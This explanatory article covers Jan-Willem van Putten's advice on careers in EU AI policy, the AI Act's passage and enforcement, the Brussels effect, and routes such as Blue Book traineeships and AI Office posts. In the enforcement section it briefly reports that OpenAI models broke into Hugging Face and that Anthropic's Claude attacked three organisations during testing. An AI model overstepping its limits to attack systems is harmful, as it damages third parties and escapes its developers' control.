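# Jan-Willem van Putten's advice on careers in European AI policy

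## Who is Jan-Willem van Putten, and where has he given this advice?

Jan-Willem van Putten is a Dutch social entrepreneur who helps people find jobs where they can influence public policy. In 2021 he co-founded Training for Good, a charity, with Cillian Crosson and Steve Thompson. Since 2022 the charity's EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a programme of study and work experience, has prepared people for careers working on the European Union's rules for artificial intelligence (AI). He now directs The School for Moral Ambition, a foundation in Amsterdam that places experienced professionals in public-interest organisations.

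His advice is to work on those rules, because a newcomer with the right knowledge can have a lot of influence. The fullest version under his name is a post he wrote with Crosson, *4 lessons from EAs working in European policy* (2022). ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.) They argued that the public and other civil servants still treated AI as a lesser topic, so an official who knew something about AI could soon become the government's expert. They told readers to look at the full range of policy jobs before choosing one, and to build a network early. They wrote this ten months before ChatGPT came out, and few officials would call AI a lesser topic now.

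### Working life

Van Putten spent more than three years in management consulting, at the strategy firms OC&C and EY-Parthenon, according to a short biography by WISE, an education initiative of the Qatar Foundation. He went into consulting after writing a thesis on wasted talent, according to the programme notes to The Existential Hope Podcast's *How to build a career that actually changes the world* (2026), an hour-long interview with him.

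Van Putten had also founded several non-profits and social enterprises in education by the time Training for Good introduced its founders in October 2021. He had helped launch a ten-month "Impact Challenge" at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which was meant to improve the ministry's decisions. He had also worked as a freelance consultant for the Dutch government on projects about AI and decision making, which is his earliest known work on AI policy.

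He came to training through effective altruism. The launch announcement describes him as the former director of Effective Altruism Netherlands, the movement's national organisation. EA Netherlands lists him as a former board member in a 2026 call for new board members, and he may have held both posts. As director he organised workshops for a slightly older audience than usual, with an average age of about 35. In a comment under the launch announcement, he reported that three of the 25 participants had committed to large changes, such as pledging a lot of money or switching to jobs with more impact. He noted that he had no control group but still took the result as a good sign. The evidence is weak, since the participants had signed up for a programme about doing more good and some might have changed course anyway. But The School for Moral Ambition is now based on the same idea, that working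 professionals will change careers if someone shows them how.

Training for Good did not start out as an AI organisation. Its three founders met on the 2021 incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, a London organisation that teaches people to start charities, and received a seed grant of $175,000 from it. They planned four pilot programmes: salary negotiation for people who work in order to donate, careers in the civil service, an introduction to effective altruism for executives, and grantmaking. They treated the first year as an exploration and put the chance of dropping at least one pilot at about 65%. Charity Entrepreneurship reports in its profile *Training for Good* that they ran six programmes in nine months, then replaced all six with others that looked more promising. The replacements included the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and the Tarbell Fellowship, which is for journalists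 who want to cover AI.

Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian who founded The School for Moral Ambition with van Putten and three others, describes these years in *After 10 Years of Writing, It's Time to Take Action* (2024). He writes that he met van Putten in June 2023. By Bregman's account, van Putten saw several years before ChatGPT that AI could be very important and that the Dutch government lacked the knowledge to regulate it, so he set out to lure experts from Big Tech to Brussels. Bregman adds that the fellows made significant contributions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but he does not specify the contributions.

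Parts of this account don't fit well with what Training for Good published at the time. Its October 2021 launch plans include no AI programme. It opened the fellowship in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expected many applicants to be students or recent graduates. Van Putten may well have worried about AI earlier, during his freelance work. But the story of experts poached from Silicon Valley is Bregman's, and van Putten hasn't repeated it in anything he has published about the fellowship.

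Only part of his current job concerns AI. The School for Moral Ambition lists "AI in Europe" as one of its four causes, but the three European fellowships he advertised in April 2026, in *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians*, concern food, tobacco and tax. In that article he says that a shortage of experienced lawyers, economists and communicators is holding back reform, and that private firms can offer such people several times the salary. The same argument could easily apply to AI policy, but he does not make that connection there. He seems not to have discussed AI policy in the podcast interview from the same month either, since its programme notes list food, tobacco, tax and democracy as causes and include no item on AI policy.

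Event biographies tend not to separate these roles. European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, credits him with training "hundreds of policy entrepreneurs" in AI governance, tobacco control and food. The School says it has placed 38 fellows since 2024, working on tobacco and factory farming, so the AI part of the claim presumably refers to his work at Training for Good.

### What he has said in public, and what others have said

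He was due to set out his whole case in an online talk on the evening of 5 April 2023. The organisers said he would explain why policy work may be highly tractable (meaning that effort put into it has a good chance of changing something) and how to put government budgets to the best use. He would then introduce the EU's size, powers and organisations, and the points at which someone can influence them. AI was one of four causes on the programme, alongside biosecurity, animal welfare, and global health and development. The talk was to end with tips on finding vacancies, building a network and acquiring the necessary skills. No recording or slides have turned up, so the announcement is good evidence of the subjects he meant to cover but not of what he argued about them.

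More survives in writing, nearly all of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he posts as "Jan-Willem". He published three calls there for applicants to the fellowship: Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* in March 2022, *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023* in November 2022, and *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* in September 2023. The first two use "we" for the organisation. The first gives Training for Good's reasons for running the programme, including that "breaking in" to policy is hard but people who manage it can influence coming laws. As co-director he presumably agreed with these reasons, but he did not argue for them there in his own name.

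He speaks more freely in comments on other people's posts. On 31 March 2025, for example, he replied to Joris's *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble* with his own impressions of how much influence young people can have in Brussels. Even in comments he sometimes speaks for the charity, as when he told a reader interested in biological risks that "we" had decided to limit the first round of placements to AI and cybersecurity.

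*4 lessons* needs the most care, because van Putten co-wrote it but much of it is other people's opinion. He and Crosson drew the lessons from a two-hour event with about ten European policy makers, all from the effective altruism community, and asked readers not to "update too strongly" on them. The case for a career in party politics, for instance, comes from "some of our experts". The closing advice to explore the field before settling on a path is his and Crosson's own, so it is safer to quote as van Putten's view.

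Crosson wrote some texts that could be mistaken for van Putten's. The forum's page for *Training for Good* lists Crosson as the author of the charity's plans for 2023 and of *Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy* (2023), a list of openings and reading. Thijs Jacobs, Jana Wilke and Moritz von Knebel ran a policy careers programme with van Putten's support. In *What we've learned from running an Impactful Policy Careers*, they thank him for bringing them together, but the findings are theirs. Anonymous posts about policy careers are not evidence of what van Putten thinks, even if they are well informed.

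### How the EU makes and enforces a law

The jobs he recommends are hard to understand without knowing who does what in Brussels, and the AI Act is a convenient example. Csernatoni (2025) describes it in *The EU's AI Power Play* as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict duties for others, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots.

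Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive body, draft nearly all EU legislation. They published their draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then amend the Commission's draft and must agree on a single text. Citizens directly elect the members of the Parliament. One or two members, called rapporteurs, lead the work on each law, and their assistants and political advisers do much of the drafting. The Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Civil servants and diplomats from each country go through the text line by line before the ministers vote, and a law normally needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

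The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Negotiators for both met the Commission in closed talks called trilogues and reached a deal that December. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the law entered into force in August.

The text changed a good deal after the Commission's draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's arrival made the subject urgent. An assistant in Parliament or an official in a national ministry could therefore affect the law long after the Commission had finished its draft. Outsiders could too, because companies, campaigners and think tanks (organisations that research policy questions and try to get governments to act on their findings) lobby at every stage. Two think tanks,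 The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies, had agreed to host fellows from September 2022. Judging by the dates alone, fellows could have contributed to the AI Act, as Bregman claims.

Enforcement is a separate, newer job. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without each country having to pass its own version. The bans took effect in February 2025, the duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those providers a year later. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which is also meant to help Europe develop its own AI. In *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, Sioli called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin", though a sceptic might say the two aims will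 sometimes conflict.

National governments do most of the remaining enforcement. Each one appoints authorities to check the AI systems sold or used in its country, so it must find staff who understand the law. Many AI policy jobs are therefore outside Brussels.

The law can also change again, through the same three institutions. Csernatoni describes a turn towards deregulation and warns that it could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms. That credibility affects the case for working there. Charity Entrepreneurship reported that Training for Good's fellows were expected to influence American and British regulation as well, through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them.

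## Why did he think EU policy could shape AI beyond Europe?

Training for Good's case for working in Brussels depends on EU rules influencing other countries' laws. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile *Training for Good* outlines the argument. The charity trains people and helps them get policy jobs, and in 2023 it hoped to move four to eight of them into full-time work on AI governance in Europe. They would then help shape European AI policy, presumably for the better, and that policy would influence regulation in the United States and Britain through the Brussels effect.

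In the November 2022 call for applicants, which van Putten posted, Training for Good also said it thought EU policy could be a "particularly important lever" on AI, and that many people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, were neglecting it. If so, one more capable person would make a bigger difference in Brussels than in a place that already had plenty. But the charity gave no figures, and people may also avoid a field because there is little to achieve in it. Again, this was the charity's argument, and van Putten did not make it in his own name.

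### What the Brussels effect is

The term comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its standards around the world without using international institutions or asking other countries to cooperate.

She set five conditions for this. The EU's market must be so large that companies don't want to leave it. The EU must have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. It must also choose stricter rules than other countries, or companies would have nothing to change. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as Europe's 450 million consumers, rather than to investors, who can take their money elsewhere. It must also be difficult or expensive for a company to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else.

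If these conditions hold, companies may apply the EU's rules to all their customers (the de facto effect), because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Other governments may also pass similar laws (the de jure effect), partly because companies that already follow the EU's rules lobby against conflicting rules.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has had both effects. Alex Engler's *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, 2022) gives the example of websites that ask visitors worldwide for consent to cookies. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. They also count six countries that have adopted similar rules, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand.

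The AI Act also applies directly abroad, which is easy to confuse with the Brussels effect. As Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, it binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU. An American company that obeys the Act for its European customers is following the law, and the de facto Brussels effect begins only when it gives its customers in Texas the same product.

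### An example: a chatbot model

Suppose an American company sells access to a general-purpose model in Europe and elsewhere, and the EU requires it to reduce the risk that the model helps people carry out cyberattacks. In Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis, the company must first decide whether to stay in Europe, which they estimated at 15% or more of the world market for AI. It will stay if it can still make a profit there after paying to comply.

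It must then decide whether to sell the European version everywhere. It has already paid to develop that version, so it only needs to compare what it would earn outside Europe in each case:

- **With one version**, it earns the revenue from the compliant model, minus the cost of extending compliance to more customers.
- **With two versions**, it earns the revenue from the non-compliant model, minus the cost of building and maintaining a second product and of meeting other countries' rules separately.

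Some invented figures show how this can go either way. The non-compliant model would bring in €10 billion outside Europe. The compliant model would bring in €9.9 billion, because it refuses more requests and loses some customers. The additional compliance work would cost €50 million. Selling only the compliant model would therefore leave the company with €9.85 billion.

If the company can only meet the rule by changing how it trains the model, a second version needs its own training run, which might cost €400 million. Selling two versions would leave €9.6 billion, so the company sells the European model to everyone. But if filtering European users' requests is enough, and running the filter separately costs €20 million, selling two versions leaves €9.98 billion, so the rest of the world gets the model without the filter.

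Siegmann and Anderljung call the costly case "early forking", because the two products separate near the start of development. Their example of the cheap case is Tesla, which used an update to limit its Autopilot driving software in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Whether a rule spreads can therefore depend on its wording, which gives a well-informed official something specific to work on. A company can also release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, so even a costly requirement may take time to have an effect abroad.

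### Four ways to have an influence

In its 2022 call, Training for Good listed four main ways in which fellows might have an impact:

- **Technical standards.** The AI Act sets general requirements, and standards bodies turn them into detailed specifications. The charity expected this work to last until spring 2025.
- **International cooperation.** Its examples were export controls and "compute governance", meaning control over the computing power that AI developers need.
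- **Enforcement.** It called this "a prerequisite for a Brussels Effect to come into existence".
- **Present and future laws.** Fellows could influence the last stage of the AI Act negotiations and build up experience for later laws, including an expected revision of the Act.

The claim about enforcement is easy to defend, because a company that expects no inspections or fines can ignore the rules even in Europe. The company in the example would then never build a compliant model to sell in the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung make the same point, and add that competent enforcement lowers costs for companies because they know what the regulator expects.

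A job at a regulator can therefore matter as much as one in Parliament, and probably more once a law has passed. Fellows who started placements in September 2023 did so about three months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. They had little time to influence the text, but almost three years to learn the subject before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in 2024. It found a consensus that whether AI rules stay useful as the technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical details. This is modest evidence, since the researchers had invited 203 people and hardly any of those who replied worked in industry.

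### How far would the rules spread?

When Training for Good wrote its 2022 call, it could draw on two detailed forecasts, which seem to disagree. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the AI Act, while Engler expected only a limited Brussels effect.

Their forecasts for particular products differ less. Both expected the Act to change AI in medical devices and machinery worldwide, because manufacturers prefer a single production process. Engler added that foreign companies, governments and international standards bodies would help write the detailed standards, so the EU would not be setting the rules alone.

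He expected a strong effect on platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms use data from a worldwide network and are hard to divide by country. By contrast, he thought a developer that builds separate models to screen CVs for different employers could follow the EU's rules in Europe and ignore the most expensive rules elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung were more hopeful about hiring software, but they also thought the result would depend on how regional the industry was and whether customers saw compliance as a sign of quality.

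They differ more clearly on chatbots. Engler thought most websites would tell all visitors that they were talking to an AI, because adding a notice is easy. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect would probably be weak, because showing the notice only to Europeans is just as easy.

Both forecasts are incomplete on general-purpose models, where fellows would most want an answer. They were based on the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for these models. Engler did not assess them as a separate category. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some of them, but only if the final law covered them and compliance required early changes, such as different training. The law now covers them. Whether it requires early changes depends on how the Commission applies it, which is another reason to take the enforcement jobs seriously.

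Their study also exposes a weakness in the last step of Training for Good's argument, which is about *regulation* in the US and UK. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US federal government was unlikely to copy the Act, although states such as California might. They expected copying mainly in countries that trade heavily with the EU, which fits Britain better. They argued that the Act could affect America mostly through companies. Training for Good would have had a stronger argument if it had said that EU rules could change what American companies do, whatever Congress decides.

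The Brussels effect can also spread bad rules. Siegmann and Anderljung saw this as a reason to take special care in designing the Act. It is a good argument for sending knowledgeable people to Brussels, but it also makes their mistakes more harmful.

### Europe or the United States?

In the list of career resources that Crosson posted in October 2023, Training for Good encouraged people to "seriously consider a career in US policy" and expected many people to have more impact in AI policy there than in Brussels. The reading list in the same post included Engler's sceptical article.

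The charity did not explain this judgement there, but the likely reason is that American companies are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe, and the US government can regulate them directly, without relying on a Brussels effect.

This doesn't make the fellowship a mistake. It was open only to EU citizens, many of whom would struggle to get a job in the US government, and the 2022 call pointed people who wanted to work on US policy to American programmes. For a Dutch or Polish graduate who can't easily work in Washington, the useful comparison is between Brussels, a national government and a career outside policy. Someone who can work in either Brussels or Washington has a harder choice, and the charity's enthusiasm for Brussels doesn't show that it is the better of the two.

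### The AI Act in December 2026

Three of the four paths have lasted longer than a reader in 2022 might have expected, or have opened up since. The work on standards is far from finished. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, and published their first harmonised standard under the Act only in October 2026. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and refers their providers to a code of practice instead.

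The revision came early, with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) explains that Parliament approved it in June 2026 to help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions. The Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The new law postpones the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028. The law also bans apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent. That ban took effect this month, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the ninth prohibition.

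In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers these changes more cosmetic than real. She believes the Act regulates too much and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. But the delay matters for the Brussels effect, because the postponed duties cover the high-risk systems where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect on companies. Much of their forecast therefore remains untested.

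Some early signs suggest that companies outside the EU pay attention to the Act. Nearly half of those that cite it in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026). Bradford's theory predicts this kind of behaviour, but a company can cite a law without changing its products. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence from impact.

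Few governments have copied the Act. Chile's legislature is one that has drawn on it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, but CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* says no other major power has adopted similar rules. It cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who finds the law too complex to copy because it combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Another explanation it gives is that the EU moved ahead of international talks instead of working through them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the theory may overestimate the Act's global impact because of the nature of the AI market and the law itself.

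The United States has resisted more openly. Brussels has so far failed to win Donald Trump over to a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). EU leaders are trying again now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening for talks with Congress about global rules, but does not expect quick results.

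Enforcement is now the best test of Training for Good's argument. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. The Commission may soon use these powers against two American companies. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent questions to both in October.

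Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

It may not have the power to go further, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that people familiar with the case had told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches so far. If the Commission's reading prevails, officials in Brussels could influence how American companies test their models before anyone in Europe uses them. Otherwise their influence would begin only when a company brings a model to the European market.

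Even then, the Commission needs people who can check what companies tell it. Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations called for full enforcement. They warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build up the capacity to verify them. The Future Society is one of the think tanks that agreed to host Training for Good's fellows.

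## Which jobs lead into European AI policy, and what skills do they require?

The European Commission has started looking for people who can check what AI companies tell it. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a call for about 40 people to help enforce the AI Act from 2027, if the budget allows.

That office did not exist when the fellowship began. In 2022 Training for Good offered to help fellows apply to the Commission, to party politics and to "related policy jobs". Crosson's October 2023 list of openings was more specific. For beginners, it included the Commission's Blue Book traineeship, traineeships in national governments, junior posts at think tanks, and work as an assistant to a member of the European Parliament (MEP). For mid-career people, it added the AI Office, which the Commission was still planning. Jobs at the EU institutions are mostly for EU citizens.

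### The Blue Book traineeship

About 1,000 people start a Blue Book traineeship at the European Commission each March and October. They spend five months in one unit, a team with its own policy area, where they typically write briefings and attend meetings. The Commission pays them about €1,538 a month (European Commission, 2026). Applicants need a three-year degree and a good command of two official EU languages, one of which must be English, French or German. There is no upper age limit. From March 2027 the Commission will also take up to 100 people with vocational qualifications.

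The European Commission receives around 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 traineeship places, according to its *Commission adopts new inclusive traineeship rules* (2026), so about one applicant in 18 gets in. The odds depend on nationality because the Commission uses quotas to balance countries. Between 2019 and 2022, it accepted 31.6% of Estonian applicants but 5.9% of Italians. Those figures come from *EAs interested in EU policy*, a guide that a Commission employee wrote in early 2023 after completing the traineeship.

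According to the European Commission's *Process overview* and its more detailed page *Phase 1*, selection works like this:

1. Applicants send a form with proof of their degrees, languages and experience. The Commission scores the forms and checks the documents.
2. Those who pass enter the "Virtual Blue Book", a pool with about three candidates for every place.
3. They can apply for up to three positions, one in each of three rounds, with a separate cover letter each time. Units may contact them for an informal interview.
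4. The Traineeships Office sends successful candidates a written offer. Anyone who refuses it gets no other offer in that session. Units with empty places can still approach candidates who have no offer.

The application deadline for Blue Book traineeships starting in March 2027 was 4 September 2026. Applications for the October intake officially open in February, but EU4Moldova's *Blue Book Traineeship programme* (2026) announced the 2026 opening only on 17 March. Anyone who wants to start in October 2027 should begin checking in February.

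People who want a European Commission traineeship may need to do it before working elsewhere in the EU institutions. The Commission's *Eligibility criteria* exclude anyone with more than six weeks' experience at any EU institution, including in an MEP's office. The Commission revised its traineeship rules in July 2026, so applicants should check whether this limit still applies.

Vincent Niger, a nurse finishing a master's degree in public health, applied to the Blue Book and several other schemes at once. *Vincent Niger's Quick takes* (Niger, 2025) lists nine applications, eight to EU bodies and one to an NGO. Two were rejected at the first stage, five got no reply, one led to an interview but no answer, and one got him a Blue Book place in the Commission's health emergency department. He wants to work on biological risks, so his results are a poor guide to the competition for AI posts,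 but they show why it is sensible to apply widely.

The guide's author, an insider, unofficially estimates that only 5% to 20% of trainees stay on. The most prestigious way to stay, the Junior Professional Programme, took 25 people from around 1,000 applicants. Managers rarely advertise other temporary jobs publicly, so trainees mostly hear about them from colleagues. This is a practical reason to follow van Putten and Crosson's advice to build a network early.

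Five months on €1,538, with no job at the end for most people, is also hard to manage without savings. Van Putten wrote in a forum comment that he knew of many people from poorer families who had avoided careers like this because of low pay and insecurity.

### Staff jobs at the Commission

The 40 posts at the AI Office are for contract agents. They start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. The call describes four kinds of job:

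- **Technology specialists** test general-purpose models and investigate possible breaches of the Act.
- **Legal officers** work on the same investigations and help write guidelines and codes of practice.
- **Operations specialists** keep track of the office's dealings with each company.
- **Paralegals** do legal research and manage the case files.

Applicants must know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job. Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's and three years. Paralegals need a diploma and two years' experience. The European Commission set no minimum number of years of experience for the other two groups.

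Candidates had to register in the EU's database for contract staff and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes free, the office searches the forms and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. People in Brussels told Joris that the test was quite easy to pass but an invitation was hard to get. They advised candidates to apply even for jobs they didn't want, because one invitation can lead to many posts.

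Three of the four jobs are in the top group of contract agents, who earn at least €4,449 a month before EU tax and allowances, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025).

The form has closed, but registration in the database is open all year, and other departments also need people to work on AI. In spring 2026, for example, the European Commission's *Policy Officer in DG RTD* (2026) advertised a post in the research department's unit for AI in science.

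People must pass a competition to become permanent officials. The main one for beginners is open to any EU citizen with a bachelor's degree. It closed on 10 March 2026, and the previous one for generalists was in 2019, so the next may be years away. Successful candidates go on a reserve list from which EU institutions recruit. The list has room for 1,490 people, ten times as many as last time.

In *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), current and former Commission staff put the chance of reaching the list at around 5%, and the chance of then getting a job at about one in three. The combined chance is less than 2%, still better than the 0.5% success rate in 2019. Those who get a job start on €6,153 a month before tax.

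### Parliament and party politics

The European Parliament has around 2,000 accredited assistants for its 720 members, and they don't have to go through a recruitment competition. MEPs choose their own staff within a fixed monthly budget but can't hire close relatives, according to the European Parliament's *MEP staff*. They may also consider political affinity, under staff rules that Parlementaire Monitor reproduces.

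An MEP usually has two or three assistants, one of whom handles communications. The others help with legislation, so how much an assistant can do about AI depends on which laws the MEP works on. One lobbyist told Joris, "it's insane, the power in the hands of 24 year olds". Assistants' basic pay ranges from €2,377 to €10,949 a month across 19 grades.

Applicants now depend on individual vacancies, which follow no fixed timetable. Crosson's list directed readers to the period after the 2024 elections, and the next elections are not due until 2029. The 2023 guide suggests sending a CV to MEPs who work on the relevant laws, or inviting their assistants for coffee. MEPs can also take up to three trainees and study visitors at a time, according to the European Parliament (2025).

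Van Putten asked in a forum comment whether joining a political party improves the odds of getting a traineeship. The guide's author thought that membership and the contacts it brings are often crucial for Parliament, but that many MEPs also hire people from outside their party.

Parliament's political groups, which bring together like-minded national parties, have their own staff. In autumn 2025 the largest group, the centre-right EPP, looked for someone to draft amendments, briefings and voting lists on AI. The EPP Group's *Expert on Artificial Intelligence (FG IV)* (2025) required four years of university study, three years of relevant experience and excellent English or French. The basic salary was €4,319 to €8,009 a month. The group planned to check candidates' documents, put eligible candidates on a reserve list and interview those who fitted its needs.

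The centre-left S&D Group has offered traineeships to graduates aged 18 to 35. Its *General conditions governing eligibility and admission* require applicants to "share the values of the Group". That condition matters for anyone who sees party work only as a way into AI policy.

### How much influence can a young official have?

In his March 2025 reply to Joris, van Putten wrote that he had heard of several people under 30 with "a relatively large influence on AI and biorisk policy" inside the Commission. He suggested this might be because AI and biorisk (dangers such as pandemics and biological weapons) were newer areas of EU policy, and that animal welfare might not offer the same opportunities.

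He was passing on what he had heard and gave no examples. Joris had met three officials from the effective altruism community, and their experiences varied a lot. One thought he had influenced quite a few things, while another saw no impact from two years of work.

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, describes a similar range. It says that in some posts one official has nearly sole control over whole chapters of a draft law, but that most jobs have fairly little impact. It also says that the unit matters much more than seniority, and that outsiders struggle to tell which units are important. Van Putten's impression is therefore plausible, but a newcomer can't count on getting a job in an important one. If he is right that newness explains the influence of young officials, that influence may fade as the AI Office hires more specialists.

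In his reply, he also asked why Joris had written so little about think tanks and NGOs, and whether he considered them less impactful. He then asked what Joris thought of routes through the Council or the member states. He did not argue for either route. Joris answered that he had missed the day with the NGOs because of food poisoning, and that he was unsure about the Council and national governments.

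### Think tanks

Junior staff at think tanks typically study draft laws, help write reports and present proposals to officials. Each organisation sets its own requirements, pay and deadlines. Crosson's list included the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society in Brussels, as well as institutes in Germany and the Nordic countries.

Lauren Mee of Animal Advocacy Careers, which ran Joris's programme, answered van Putten's question by recommending work inside the institutions first. She argued that an additional applicant makes less difference at a think tank, and that NGOs hiring lobbyists usually want people who know the system from the inside. Training for Good often did the reverse, placing fellows at think tanks at the start of their careers. Mee was thinking mainly of animal policy, which involves different officials and NGOs, but her argument is still a good reason to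 ask a think tank where its former junior staff work now.

### What AI policy work in national capitals involves

While the Council negotiates a law, officials in a national ministry consult other ministries and suggest amendments for their country's diplomats to defend. According to the 2023 guide, such an official can sometimes have more influence on the final law than the person at the Commission who wrote the first draft. A large country has more weight in the Council, but many people there share the work on each law, while one official in a small country may handle several laws alone.

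Staff at the national authorities that enforce the AI Act demand documents from companies and investigate possible breaches, sometimes together with the AI Office.

Each country has its own traineeships, entrance procedures and pay, and there is no common hiring calendar. But governments do hire on a predictable schedule for their turns chairing the Council's meetings. The 27 governments each chair for six months and start hiring extra staff about a year beforehand. Italy's turn begins in January 2028, so its ministries should be recruiting around now. The guide recommends sending a CV to the relevant ministry or to the country's permanent representation, its embassy to the EU. Competition is often weaker than for similar jobs in Brussels, because few foreigners speak the country's language well enough to apply.

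### How technical do applicants need to be?

Training for Good never required a technical degree. In its 2022 announcement, it called a technical background a plus but "by no means a requirement", and promised extra reading for those who needed it. The 2023 call sounded more demanding because Training for Good wanted fellows who "live and breathe technology", but it accepted a deep interest in AI or a related field in place of experience or education. The charity also asked for the ability to work under pressure and for grit, meaning persistence in the face of resistance and apathy.

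The AI Office demands far more of its technology specialists, for whom it lists ten kinds of expertise, including training large models, getting round their safeguards, and protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. In its first call for these specialists, in 2024, the office asked for a master's degree in computing, engineering or a similar subject, plus at least a year of technical work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. The 2026 list is broader and includes forecasters and social scientists who run surveys. The other three kinds of job don't require a technical background, though legal officers must know the legal problems that AI raises.

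National authorities need technical staff as well. The AI Act requires each of them to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and cybersecurity, among other subjects.

Training for Good's 2022 advice is therefore still right for most policy jobs, but not for those that involve testing models. A technical degree can also help with jobs that don't require one. The Commission reportedly gives Blue Book applicants extra points for rare subjects, and about 70% of trainees have studied policy, law or economics. The Commission staff writing in 2026 also said that trainees with a background in technology, law or economics find it easier to stay on than those with a political science degree.

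Van Putten has put more emphasis on social skills. In another forum comment, he wrote that well-roundedness was "a good predictor of success" among his most successful friends in policy, consulting and private equity. He meant picking up social norms quickly, showing grit and coping with complicated social situations, which students can partly learn through sport, board roles and jobs. He admitted that he had no scientific proof, and successful friends are a biased sample. But the 2023 guide also lists communication and a willingness to network among the main requirements at the Commission, and adds that having an impact there often takes skill at "office politics".

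### A workshop for choosing between the routes

Training for Good also ran the Impactful Policy Careers workshops, which helped people compare these options. After it changed strategy, it no longer had time for them, so van Putten passed them on to Jacobs, Wilke and von Knebel, two of whom had taken part in the workshops.

The course lasted four weeks in late 2022, with preparatory work and a two-hour online session each week. Participants first learned about different policy jobs, then considered which causes and roles suited them and whether they might do harm. In the third week they each wrote a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how their career would lead to better policy. In the last week they put questions to people with two to ten years' experience in policy.

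One of the tools was a weighted factor model. The user chooses the factors that matter in a job, gives them weights that add up to 100%, and scores every option on each factor. The user then multiplies each score by the factor's weight and adds up the results to get a total for each option.

Here is an invented example, with scores out of 10, for a graduate who has no party connections but speaks the language of a small EU country:

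| Factor | Weight | Blue Book traineeship | Assistant to an MEP | National ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on AI policy | 40% | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Chance of getting in | 30% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Skills and contacts for later jobs | 20% | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Pay | 10% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | 100% | **4.5** | **6.1** | **6.3** |

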